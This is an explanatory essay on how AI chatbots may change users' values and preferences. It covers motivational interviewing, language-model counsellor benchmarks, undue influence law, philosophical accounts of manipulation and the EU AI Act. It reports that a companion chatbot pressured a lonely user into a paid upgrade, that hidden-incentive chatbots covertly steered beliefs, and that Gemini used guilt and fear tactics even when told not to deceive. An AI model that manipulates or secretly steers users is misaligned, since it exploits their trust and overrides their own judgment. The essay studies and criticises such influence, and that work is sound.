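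Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing groups. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated several options before and after talking with either a neutral or a manipulative AI agent. The groups started with similar ratings, but people who talked with the manipulative agents came to rate the best option lower and the harmful ones higher. The neutral group provides an estimate of how the others would have rated the options, on average, after talking with a neutral agent. It can't show what any particular participant would have wanted, or what people would have thought without any AI.

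Even the change from 0.7 to 0.4 may be less reliable than it looks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that people's moral preferences can shift because they have stopped considering all the information, or because they have worked out what they think. Some of the variation is noise. Tom's later weights deserve more trust if he had thought hard about his life than if he answered carelessly, but we can't tell which he did from the two numbers alone.

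### The standard can block good changes and allow bad ones

If, without therapy, the accountant would have kept wanting her father's approval, losing that wish counts against the therapy by this standard. The same would be true of many changes people seek therapy for. In a comment on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, one of the researchers behind the 2022 proposal concedes that the proposal may prevent beneficial changes, but argues that it at least guarantees the system's effects won't be arbitrarily bad.

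A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), casts doubt on that guarantee with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. His counterfactual preferences are those he would have had without the assistant. They would still include his ambition, so they favour making him a poet and keeping him one, however miserable he becomes.

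The same paper compares eight standards for judging an AI's influence and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. For example, a therapy chatbot that followed a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user endorsed them at the start. One of the most cautious standards permits an AI policy only if it rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose the chatbot could help Tom find a job nearer home that scores 7 on both family and career. The job would be worth 7.0 under either of his sets of weights, more than staying in both cases. But if he could ever come to give family a weight above 0.8, staying would score higher under those weights, and the standard would rule out this help.

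Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would limit how far an AI may move someone's preferences from a baseline instead of treating every departure as suspect. The baseline could be life without the AI, but for education they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. The natural equivalent for a therapy chatbot would be a competent therapist. This would allow the accountant's change if good therapists often bring about such changes.

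Their formulas need some repair, however. One adds up the distance from the baseline at every time step and limits the total. If the steps are months, a lasting shift of 0.1 adds 1.2 to the total in one year and 2.4 in two, so a good change that lasts counts more against the limit than one that fades. Another formula is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but it instead limits how far they are from the baseline at any one time.

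Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, looking back at the end, would not prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. On its own, this requirement would have the same weakness as Frankfurt's test, since an AI could produce the person's approval. A limit on the total influence makes that harder.

### Life without the AI may be worse

Without a chatbot, Dana would spend the next year listening mostly to her partner, and would probably end up wanting to see her friends even less. Judged by those preferences, a chatbot that told her that partners shouldn't confiscate each other's bank cards would have harmed her. A gay teenager whose family is pressing him to change his orientation is in a similar position.

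Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting their agency may require intervening. An alternative baseline is what Dana would want if she had her own money and saw her friends every week. But somebody would have to decide which influences to remove from her imagined life, and a developer who disapproved of her religion could remove it too.

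It is therefore safer to use counterfactual preferences to decide what to investigate than to settle whether a desire is the person's own. Carroll and colleagues similarly proposed in 2022 to flag large departures from these preferences for further investigation. In Tom's case, the gap of 1.8 would be a reason to read the months of conversation. A reviewer could check whether he had asked for help with his career, whether the chatbot brought up his children as readily as his prospects, and what happened when he disagreed. The reviewer could then show Tom the findings and ask whether he still wants to move.

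## Steering a person who is undecided: the rules of motivational interviewing

A chatbot that asked a user about his career more readily than about his children would be steering him. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing steer clients in this way on purpose. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed the method, which began in addiction treatment in the 1980s. The typical client is ambivalent, with reasons both to change and to stay the same. Miller and Rollnick (2023) define the method in *Motivational Interviewing* as a style of conversation that aims to make people more motivated and committed to change for their own reasons.

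### How the method works

The counsellor starts by getting to know the client, mostly through open questions and reflections. An open question might be "What's a normal Friday like for you?" A reflection restates what the client has said and sometimes adds to its meaning. The counsellor and client then agree on a possible change to discuss, such as drinking less.

Next, the counsellor draws out change talk, the client's own statements in favour of the change. Sustain talk is the client's arguments for carrying on as before. The counsellor asks for more detail about change talk, but acknowledges sustain talk politely without asking for more. When the client sounds ready, the counsellor strengthens the commitment by working out what the client will do and when. Planning too early can put off an ambivalent client.

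Suppose Marcus tells a counsellor, "I was late for work twice last month because of drinking. But Friday at the pub is the only time I see my friends." The counsellor says, "Being late bothered you." Marcus replies, "Yeah. My dad was always late, and everyone knew why." The counsellor says, "You don't want people to think that about you," and Marcus answers, "No. I should probably stop drinking on weeknights."

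The counsellor could instead have reflected the other half of his remark: "Fridays are when you see your friends." Marcus might then have said, "They're the only people I talk to outside work. I'm not giving that up." Both reflections are accurate and free of opinion, but they lead him to argue for opposite sides. In an account of the *evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller recalls trainees interrupting a demonstration to ask how he chose which remarks to reflect. Their questions made him realise he had been following rules without knowing it.

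Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, attributes the effect to people's tendency to stay consistent with what they have said. People who argue for one side of a question that matters to them, without feeling coerced, tend to move toward that side. In a New Zealand trial from 2001, people with alcohol dependence drank heavily less often six months after motivational interviewing than after equally attentive but non-directive counselling. This suggests that the steering itself helped. But because the method works best when clients don't feel pushed, they may not notice the steering unless the counsellor mentions it.

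### When a counsellor may steer

Miller thinks counsellors should decide consciously whether to steer a client. He considers it none of the counsellor's business whether a client should have children. He is somewhat inclined to steer a teenager toward using condoms, and more clearly inclined to steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, especially in an addiction clinic, where people expect it. He would also steer a drunk driver, who endangers others, and a soldier who plays Russian roulette. In all these cases, he thinks the decision is ultimately the client's.

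When the counsellor should not steer, the alternative is equipoise, which means deliberately not favouring either side of the client's choice. Donating a kidney is another standard example, because a healthy person would be accepting a risk for someone else's benefit, and no medical fact can settle whether they should. Counsellors can practise equipoise even if they have an opinion, but it takes effort because they can favour one side without meaning to, as Carl Rogers did in his taped sessions.

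A personal stake in the outcome is also a reason not to steer. A counsellor whose brother is waiting for the kidney may sincerely overestimate how much donating would mean to the client, and each choice of what to reflect will seem reasonable at the time. If the counsellor openly argued for donation, the client could discount the argument as coming from an interested party. Motivational interviewing weakens this defence because the client makes the arguments herself.

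### Lists of pros and cons

To maintain equipoise, Miller recommends a decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the pros and cons of each option. Even this balanced exercise can change what people do. Carey and colleagues (2006) ran a randomised trial with 509 heavy-drinking students. Motivational interviewing reduced their drinking, but those who also did a decisional balance drank no less than the controls. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded students of what they enjoyed about alcohol. Collins and Carey (2005) had tested the exercise alone on 131 student drinkers and found no effect after two weeks or six months.

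Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found a similar pattern in four experiments on people's real-life goals. Considering both sides lowered commitment among people still deciding whether to pursue a goal but raised it among those who had already decided, perhaps because they defended their decision to themselves.

The evidence isn't entirely consistent. One meta-analysis of programmes for student drinkers found larger effects when they included a decisional balance. But two of its 12 studies hadn't used one, and in nine others its effect couldn't be separated from that of the rest of the programme. The remaining study was the 2006 trial, in which the decisional balance did harm.

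These results make a decisional balance a poor way to get people to quit drinking, which is why Miller and Rollnick stopped recommending it for that purpose. The results also raise a problem for equipoise. A woman who is unsure about leaving her husband stays with him until she acts, so anything that weakens her commitment to leaving makes her more likely to stay. Her commitment might have fallen because she now sees the disadvantages of leaving more clearly, in which case the exercise worked as intended. A counsellor can still reduce the bias toward staying by asking what she would lose by spending another year undecided.

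### How raters code a session

The usual tool for rating sessions is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, instruct coders to identify the target change first and then listen to a random 20-minute segment. Coders score the counsellor from 1 to 5 on cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. They also count particular kinds of remark, including these:

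- **Persuade:** the counsellor openly tries to change the client's opinions, attitudes or behaviour with arguments, facts or personal stories, or gives advice without acknowledging that the client is free to reject it.
- **Persuade with Permission:** the counsellor does the same, but the client has asked for an opinion, the counsellor has asked to give one, or the wording leaves the client free to ignore it.
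- **Emphasising Autonomy:** the counsellor makes clear that the decision belongs to the client. Telling clients that they are capable of changing doesn't count.

Coders count neutral facts as Giving Information, along with remarks that could be either information or persuasion. Small differences in wording can change the code. A counsellor who calls cardiac rehabilitation the best choice for most people in the client's situation is giving information. Calling it the best choice "for you" is persuading, and adding "What do you think about this as an option?" makes it persuading with permission. This last code seems generous, since the client hears the advice before the question. Moyers and colleagues partly address this by letting coders lower the partnership score if the request for permission sounds insincere or the client has no time to answer.

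Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I keep waking up at four, and I think it's the wine. But those two glasses are the only part of the day that's mine." The target change is drinking less, and the chatbot could reply in several ways.

| Possible reply | MITI codes |
| --- | --- |
| "The wine is what's waking you. Stop for two weeks and you'll sleep properly again." | Persuade |
| "I'd suggest two weeks without wine to see if you sleep better, but that might not suit you. What do you think?" | Persuade with Permission; Seeking Collaboration |
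| "Whether you cut down is up to you. You're worn out from waking up at four." | Emphasising Autonomy; Reflection |

Only the reply that tells her to stop is coded against the chatbot. The reply about being worn out is coded favorably and gives no advice, but it leaves out the half of her message about the evening being hers. She will probably respond by talking about how tired she is, which is change talk. The suggestion of two weeks without wine is more open about what the chatbot is steering her toward.

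The MITI's Persuade code covers only overt attempts to persuade, so it doesn't count selective reflection, which can even raise the score for cultivating change talk. A high MITI score therefore shows that a counsellor steers skilfully, but not that steering was appropriate. Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that the MITI is of limited value when a counsellor has chosen equipoise. The score also can't show how well the steering worked. According to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, from CASAA, the University of New Mexico centre behind the manual, the code is too brief to measure the client's change talk.

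### Language models as motivational interviewers

Language models score well on the MITI. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had ten models write the counsellor's replies in 96 practice sessions. The coders found no persuading or confronting by any model, but all except the strongest models seldom affirmed the client, emphasised autonomy or sought collaboration. The three best models then wrote replies for 34 real sessions conducted by an addiction psychiatrist. Complex reflections, which add substantial meaning to what the client said, made up at least 96 per cent of the models' reflections and 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions.

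The comparison favours the models in some ways. The psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words, compared with 27 to 46 for the models, and a well-timed "yeah" earns no credit under the MITI. Each model reply also continued a conversation that the psychiatrist had led, so the models never had to deal with the consequences of their own earlier replies. In a study cited by Jha and colleagues, GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and averaged only 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5 on the MITI's two pairs of scores, though it had simpler instructions.

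*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with therapists on 3,706 replies from 154 sessions. An automated judge rated how well the model's replies fit the conversation, giving them an average of 0.72 out of 1. When their replies differed most, the therapists were often clarifying something or ending the session, while the model kept reflecting and empathising.

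Models can also elicit a lot of change talk. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026), 18 adults discussed exercise with a language model, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. The median share of change talk was 91 per cent with the model, 73 per cent with the human and 67 per cent with the script. However, the participants were pretending to be inactive, and two thirds already exercised as much as guidelines recommend. They may have found it easier to play along with the model.

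Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested a GPT-4o chatbot on 106 smokers. An automated rater rated 98 per cent of its remarks as consistent with motivational interviewing. A week after one conversation, typically about 20 minutes long, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. The importance they gave to quitting rose by 0.5 points, and their readiness to quit didn't change significantly.

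The study had no control group, and the researchers mostly selected people with low confidence, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the rise in confidence. Importance and readiness, which they didn't select for in the same way, rose much less.

The wider evidence on behaviour is also thin. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies of AI systems that used motivational interviewing, many of them simple scripted chatbots. Only three were randomised trials, and only three reported substantial changes in behaviour. Current models are much more capable than any of the systems studied, so they may be better at steering people.

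Researchers often treat movement toward the target as success. In *MIThinker* (2026), for example, experts rated AI counsellors partly on whether they successfully motivated the client. This makes sense for quitting smoking, but in a conversation about a marriage, a chatbot would score higher for pushing the user toward whichever target somebody had chosen.

### Three undecided users

Suppose Priya asks a chatbot whether she should quit smoking. The harm of smoking is well established, and the company that runs the chatbot presumably doesn't sell cigarettes. The chatbot may steer her toward quitting, but it should first ask her permission and tell her she can have just the facts. If she says she knows the risks and wants to keep smoking, it should stop encouraging her to quit.

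Daniel can't decide whether to leave his wife. This calls for equipoise, which means the chatbot shouldn't steer him either way. But he mostly writes to it after arguments, when he is thinking about his reasons for leaving. If the chatbot reflects whatever he feels most strongly, it will build a case for divorce that nobody intended. To be even-handed, it has to ask about ordinary days too. If his wife were violent, the chatbot shouldn't be neutral about his safety, but whether to end the marriage would still be his decision.

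Ruth is thinking of leaving the religion she grew up in. A chatbot should ask her what the decision depends on before it helps her list pros and cons. If what matters most to her is whether the religion is true, a list of the friends she would lose and the guilt she would escape leaves out the main question and treats her faith as a lifestyle, even if it gives both sides equal space. The chatbot should also avoid treating her doubts as progress or as a problem to overcome, because the same techniques could lead her out of the religion or back into it.

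### Who decides which choices call for equipoise?

Miller likes a test from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, then asks whether the waitress would accept the counsellor having no opinion about this client's choice. She would probably object if the client were a drunk driver.

The test works less well for Ruth, because the answer depends on where the waitress lives. In a devout town, she might want the counsellor to keep Ruth in the religion. The waitress's objection to neutrality is a reason to consider steering, but it can't justify steering on its own.

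Leaving the decision to each counsellor has the opposite weakness, because a counsellor who feels strongly about divorce may sincerely classify it as a health risk. With a chatbot, the developer makes the decision, and may have a commercial stake in some of the choices users make.

A reasonable default is for a chatbot to offer to steer only when the danger is serious and supported by good evidence, people on both sides of the choice would recognise it as a harm, and the company doesn't gain from the outcome. Smoking meets these conditions, but an ordinary unhappy marriage or a loss of faith does not. Except in an emergency, users should be able to ask for equipoise, meaning no steering either way, on any of these subjects, even smoking.

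Vaccination is a harder case. One of the studies that Karve and colleagues reviewed tested a chatbot designed to reduce hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines. Hesitant people agree that severe illness is bad, but many doubt the evidence about the vaccine or distrust those who provide it. This default would permit steering, but the chatbot should state its aim and show its evidence. Users who later found out that it had been choosing which of their doubts to discuss would have a new reason for distrust.

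## Undue influence and manipulation

A chatbot that conceals its aim from a hesitant user may be manipulating him, and a therapist who did the same for money could be taken to court. Undue influence is a legal term for misusing someone's trust or dependence to obtain a decision they did not make freely. Judges developed the doctrine in disputes about gifts, loans and wills, so it protects people's property more than their desires. But in therapy, as in these disputes, someone can fully understand and agree to something and still be acting on another person's will.

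### How courts presume undue influence

The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each case, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls described two kinds of undue influence. The first is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the second, one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any specific act of persuasion, because someone who trusts an adviser completely may agree to whatever he proposes.

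Influence of this quieter kind leaves little evidence, so courts allow a claimant to rely on a presumption. She has to show two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other person, or he had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it.

The court can then infer undue influence unless the other person produces evidence against it. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation has to be. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without the second condition, courts would have to suspect every child's birthday present to a parent and every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's bill.

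In some relationships, including solicitor and client or medical adviser and patient, the claimant doesn't have to prove that she trusted the other person. Courts conclusively presume that he had influence over her, though not that he misused it. Lord Nicholls did not list psychotherapists among these relationships. A psychiatrist is a medical adviser, but the client of a therapist without medical training might have to prove that she trusted the therapist, which shouldn't be difficult.

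Independent advice is evidence against undue influence, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's influence. A therapist therefore can't defend a suspicious gift from a client just by showing that the client understood what she was doing.

### California's four factors

California has put a definition into statute. As FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* sets it out, undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider four factors:

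- the victim's vulnerability, for example through illness, isolation, emotional distress or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it
- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a health professional, spiritual adviser or expert
- the influencer's tactics, such as affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy, or control over whom the victim sees
- the fairness of the result, including what the victim lost and how far the outcome departs from what the victim previously intended

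An unfair result alone is not enough to establish undue influence. But a judge can find undue influence without all four factors, according to *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019).

Suppose Arthur, aged 79, sees a therapist every week for three years after his wife's death. He then changes his will to leave the therapist his $600,000 house, which he had always meant to leave to his daughter. He was grieving and isolated, and the therapist knew this from their sessions. The therapist also had a health professional's authority. The bequest is worth far more than the $22,500 Arthur paid for about 150 sessions.

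The case then depends mostly on tactics. Arthur's family would have a strong claim if the therapist called the daughter's visits "draining" and recommended a lawyer. Their claim would be much weaker if the therapist first heard of the bequest after the funeral, even though the other three factors look just as bad.

Under English law, the presumption of undue influence could apply if Arthur gave the house away during his lifetime, but not if he left it in his will. Ashfords' *A first look at the recommendations in the Law Commission report 2025* explains that anyone who challenges a will has to prove undue influence, which is extremely difficult in practice. The Law Commission has recommended letting courts infer undue influence from evidence.

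### A lonely user buys an upgrade

Leah, who is also hypothetical, lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every evening. She has told it that she talks to nobody else. One night it writes, "I hate that I'll forget this conversation. With Premium I'd remember you, and it's half price until midnight." She pays $240 for a year.

Leah is isolated and dependent, and the company should know this because it has her messages. The chatbot uses affection and haste, both of which appear in the statute. Its authority is less clear because the statute's examples don't include friends, though they aren't exhaustive. The case would be stronger if the company marketed the chatbot as a wellness coach.

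The claim would probably fail because the transaction is fair. Leah gets a memory feature at the price everyone pays, and under *Etridge* an ordinary subscription hardly calls for an explanation. A court might decide differently if she had spent her savings on virtual presents for the chatbot.

Ignoring small transactions makes sense when the influencer is one person receiving a birthday present. But if a company persuades 500,000 lonely users with the same message, it collects $120 million, and no single purchase is worth a lawsuit. English law already makes some businesses watch for influence that they didn't exert themselves. Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol* explains that, after the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), a bank has to ensure that a borrower gets independent legal advice if a more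 than trivial part of a joint non-commercial loan benefits only the other borrower. A company that sells through a chatbot its users trust has more control over the influence than a bank does, and it profits more directly.

The accountant who stopped wanting her father's approval has no claim of undue influence. Her therapist received only the usual fees, so there is no transaction for a court to undo. To judge what happened to her desires, we need an account of manipulation that doesn't depend on a transfer of property.

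### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether influence is manipulative because it is hidden or because it bypasses a person's judgment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that, according to the summary in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), exploits vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions. Their definition explains what is wrong with secretly instructing a chatbot to change people's moral judgments.

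Manipulation can work even when it is obvious. When a mother says "Go and enjoy yourself, I'll just sit here alone", her son may see what she is doing and stay home anyway. In the DISARM experiment, labelling a chatbot's tactics removed most of its influence, which suggests that its influence depended largely on concealment. This doesn't show that visible pressure is harmless. As Smith and colleagues note, the labels lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot's ethics (d = 0.85) more than their intention to follow its advice (d = 0.52).

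Other writers define manipulation as bypassing reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), for example, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens that person's ability to reason. The mother's guilt trip counts as manipulation on this account, but so might a calm voice or a comfortable chair, because these also influence decisions without offering reasons.

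Robert Noggle proposes that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. A salesman who frightens a customer about a danger he knows to be tiny is manipulating her, while one who sincerely believes in the danger is only mistaken. This explains the difference between lying and being wrong, but it is too lenient toward sincere fanatics. A therapist who believes that no daughter should love a harsh father could wear down the accountant's affection for him by purely emotional means. By Noggle's definition, the therapist would not be manipulating her, despite imposing values on her.

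### Therapy that doesn't work by argument

Several accepted methods of therapy would be hard to justify if all influence had to work by argument. In exposure, a woman who is afraid of dogs spends time near them, starting with a quiet one on a lead, until her fear subsides. In paradoxical instruction, the therapist tells the client to do the opposite of what she has been trying to do. Someone with insomnia might try to stay awake in bed, so that she stops struggling to fall asleep. Clients are also more willing to try what a therapist suggests when the therapist's warmth makes them feel liked and understood.

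| Method | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason, taken literally | Noggle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure, explained beforehand | Acceptable | Manipulative | Acceptable |
| Paradoxical instruction, explained beforehand | Acceptable | Manipulative | Acceptable |
| Paradoxical instruction with a false explanation | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Sincere warmth | Unclear | Manipulative | Acceptable |
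| Warmth as a reward for agreeing | Manipulative | Manipulative | Usually manipulative |

Exposure therapy shows that the bypassing account needs an amendment. The woman's fear of dogs lessens through experience rather than argument, but she used her judgment to choose the method, and she ends up with a more accurate sense of how dangerous dogs are. If an influence counts as bypassing reason only when the person hasn't used their own judgment to authorise it, exposure is acceptable on every account.

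Paradoxical instruction is also acceptable if the therapist explains it. Some therapists might tell a client "I don't think you're ready to get better" in the hope that she will prove them wrong. A therapist who says this without believing it is giving her a belief that the therapist considers false. A therapist who gives the instruction and says only "I'll explain next week" is harder to judge. The therapist hides the purpose, but the client needn't come to believe anything false, so Noggle might permit what Susser and his colleagues would condemn. The therapist could largely resolve this by asking the client beforehand whether she is willing to follow instructions that will be explained later.

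Warmth is the most difficult case because the accountant can see it but may not notice its effect on her. If every unnoticed effect counted as hidden influence, nobody could be kind without manipulating people. A narrower test is whether the therapist is concealing the reason for the warmth. A therapist who likes the accountant has nothing to conceal, but one who is warmer whenever she reports skipping a call has a reason to hide. This would also be manipulation on Noggle's account, because the therapist is using her need for approval from people in authority to change her, while thinking she should stop living for that approval.

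A method is acceptable if the therapist could explain it to the client and the client would still accept it once she understood it. The chatbot's message to Leah would fail this test, since few people would be happy to learn that it expressed sadness about forgetting them because sad messages sell subscriptions. Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes even when researchers had warned them, but a method isn't acceptable just because it still works after disclosure.

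### Does a chatbot have to intend anything?

Noggle's account depends on what the influencer thinks good reasoning looks like. It is unclear whether a chatbot has any such standard, but users respond to it as though it did. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as coming from an agent, and asks how to evaluate influence that no human intention explains.

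An account of manipulation based on intention works well for some cases. If a manager instructs the chatbot to make lonely users feel guilty, the manager is using it to manipulate them. But Smith and colleagues point out that manipulation can also emerge from training and system design without a malicious instruction, for instance when a model learns it from user feedback. Leah could then receive the same message without anyone having intended it. If manipulation requires intention, she would not have been manipulated, even though her position is the same.

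In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as persuading people to support a policy. When they also told it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3 per cent of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent still did. Humans chose the goal in both cases, but in the second the model used these tactics without being told to.

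Another approach defines manipulation by the incentives that shaped the system. A chatbot would be manipulative if its training rewarded it for changing what people do, regardless of whether they used their own judgment. Investigators could check this from training records without deciding whether the chatbot has intentions. But a bad incentive doesn't prove that a particular reply was manipulative. Therapists paid by the session, for example, earn more when clients stay longer, but most don't exploit this.

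A third approach judges influence by its effects. This fits how victims see manipulation, but good arguments also change people's minds, and a failed attempt at manipulation may have no effect. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which comes from a change for the worse in their beliefs or behaviour.

Nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India found that using manipulative tactics more often doesn't always make an AI model more persuasive. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants either talked with one of two versions of the model, one of which was instructed to manipulate, or read one-sided information cards. On public policy, both versions generally persuaded people more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, even though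 one used manipulative tactics over three times as often. The tactics seemed to matter more in finance and health. The version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing beliefs in finance and at reversing them in health.

Which account to use depends on the purpose. Intention matters a great deal for assigning blame, but a developer deciding whether to change a chatbot needs to know only that its training rewarded a harmful kind of influence, or that such influence is occurring. The *Etridge* presumption is similarly practical, because it lets a court infer abuse from trust and an unexplained transaction, without direct evidence of what the influencer did.

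### A chatbot with hidden incentives

Shen and colleagues tested hidden incentives in ordinary requests for advice. They recruited 1,035 adults in the US and UK. Each participant chose a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

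The chatbot had six versions. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent or getting her to spend money. Two had a hidden incentive meant to be good for people, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The other two were neutral and gave balanced pros and cons. One version in each pair used a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances, and the other gave generic answers. At each turn, the four versions with hidden incentives could use one of three randomly selected tactics, or none.

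Participants who talked with a chatbot that had a harmful incentive were more likely to move toward the harmful belief, with an odds ratio of 2.01. If 40 per cent of the comparison group had moved that way, about 57 per cent of the harmful-incentive group would have done so, a substantial difference but less than double. If the comparison group included people whom the chatbot steered in the opposite direction, the ratio overstates the difference from a neutral chatbot.

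The average belief change of 15.8 points counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked with the neutral chatbots. Some of it is probably noise, since few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The reported effect size of 0.148 and standard deviation of 22.4 imply a net movement of only about 3 points, although the effects of good and harmful incentives may have partly cancelled out. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the changes lasted.

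They also applied existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion to every conversation. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Language models given the conversations predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But their input also included each person's first rating, so regression to the mean may explain part of these correlations.

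The versions with good hidden incentives resemble a therapist who secretly steers a client toward health. The client may benefit, but she can't weigh an aim she doesn't know about. Klenk observes that influence with a desirable goal can still use manipulative means.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI. One clause covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both clauses apply only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The first clause applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision,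 causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

The ban has applied since February 2025. Because it includes the words "or the effect", it covers distortion that nobody intended. The Act's preamble adds that the company need not intend the harm and that harm can accumulate over time. It also states that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month accept that a system may have learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending it.

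Slow value change could still meet neither threshold. During her fourteen months of conversations with a chatbot, the accountant makes small decisions, such as whether to ring her father, knowing all the relevant facts. When she finally leaves accountancy for nursing, she also knows what nurses earn. Nothing has obviously impaired her ability to make an informed decision, but she now makes it with different values. Significant harm is also hard to show, because she says she is happier.

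A high threshold makes sense for an outright ban, because a lower one might also ban charity appeals or chatbots that help people stop drinking. The Act could also cover a slow process that ended in financial ruin or self-harm. But Akbulut and colleagues chose to study effects below significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

A rule modelled on *Etridge* would catch some of these cases. If users relied on a chatbot for personal advice and their desires changed in a way that profited the company, such as coming to prefer the chatbot's company to their friends', the company would have to explain how this happened. The company has the conversations and training records, while the users do not. However, somebody would first have to measure the change, and the rule would miss changes that profit nobody. For example, three chatbots briefly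 led people to give more weight to success and status, which no company had an obvious reason to want.

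## Boundaries: role, dependence and ending the relationship

Courts deal with undue influence after someone has made a bad decision. A therapist's boundaries, the fixed limits of the professional role, help prevent the dependence that makes such influence possible. Therapist and client meet for one purpose, at a set time and place, for a fee, and expect the meetings to end. A client who relies on her therapist for company or approval is easier to influence, because she could lose the relationship by disagreeing. The accountant, for example, could easily start trying to please her therapist instead of her father.

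The client pays a fee, so she doesn't owe the therapist favours. Sessions are short, and she spends the rest of the week among people who may disagree with the therapist. Therapy also ends, which gives both of them a reason to find out whether she can manage without it.

### Crossings and violations

*The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice*, by the psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard (1993), uses "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for a departure from the usual limits of the role. A boundary violation is a crossing that harms or exploits the client. In one harmless crossing it describes, a patient who had struggled with infertility for years adopted a child and then unexpectedly gave birth, and her therapist sent flowers to the hospital. In one violation, a patient first returned her therapist's library books as a favour. When she later had trouble paying her bill, the therapist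 suggested that she clean the office once a week, and she also agreed to fetch the therapist's lunch. Because the therapist was now also her employer, she could hardly complain about the therapy without risking the work that paid for it.

Small crossings can also put pressure on a client. One therapist impulsively gave a crying client a leather tissue case, and later realised the gift was meant to head off the client's anger. It matters whether therapist and client can discuss the crossing. An analyst agreed to attend a patient's wedding, then decided against it, but later went to the funeral of the patient's first child. They talked about both decisions and agreed that the original plan to attend the wedding had been a mistake.

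Sexual misconduct usually starts with minor crossings, such as first names, personal conversation and sessions over lunch. That doesn't mean most minor crossings lead to misconduct, but Gutheil and Gabbard complain that juries and licensing boards often reason as if it did. Kroll (2001) argues that the profession has expanded the concept of boundaries too far. A list of forbidden phrases for chatbots would have the same problem, because a question like "How did your exam go?" may be kind or may be a way to draw a user back into the app, depending on why the chatbot asks and whether she can ignore it.

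### One product with several roles

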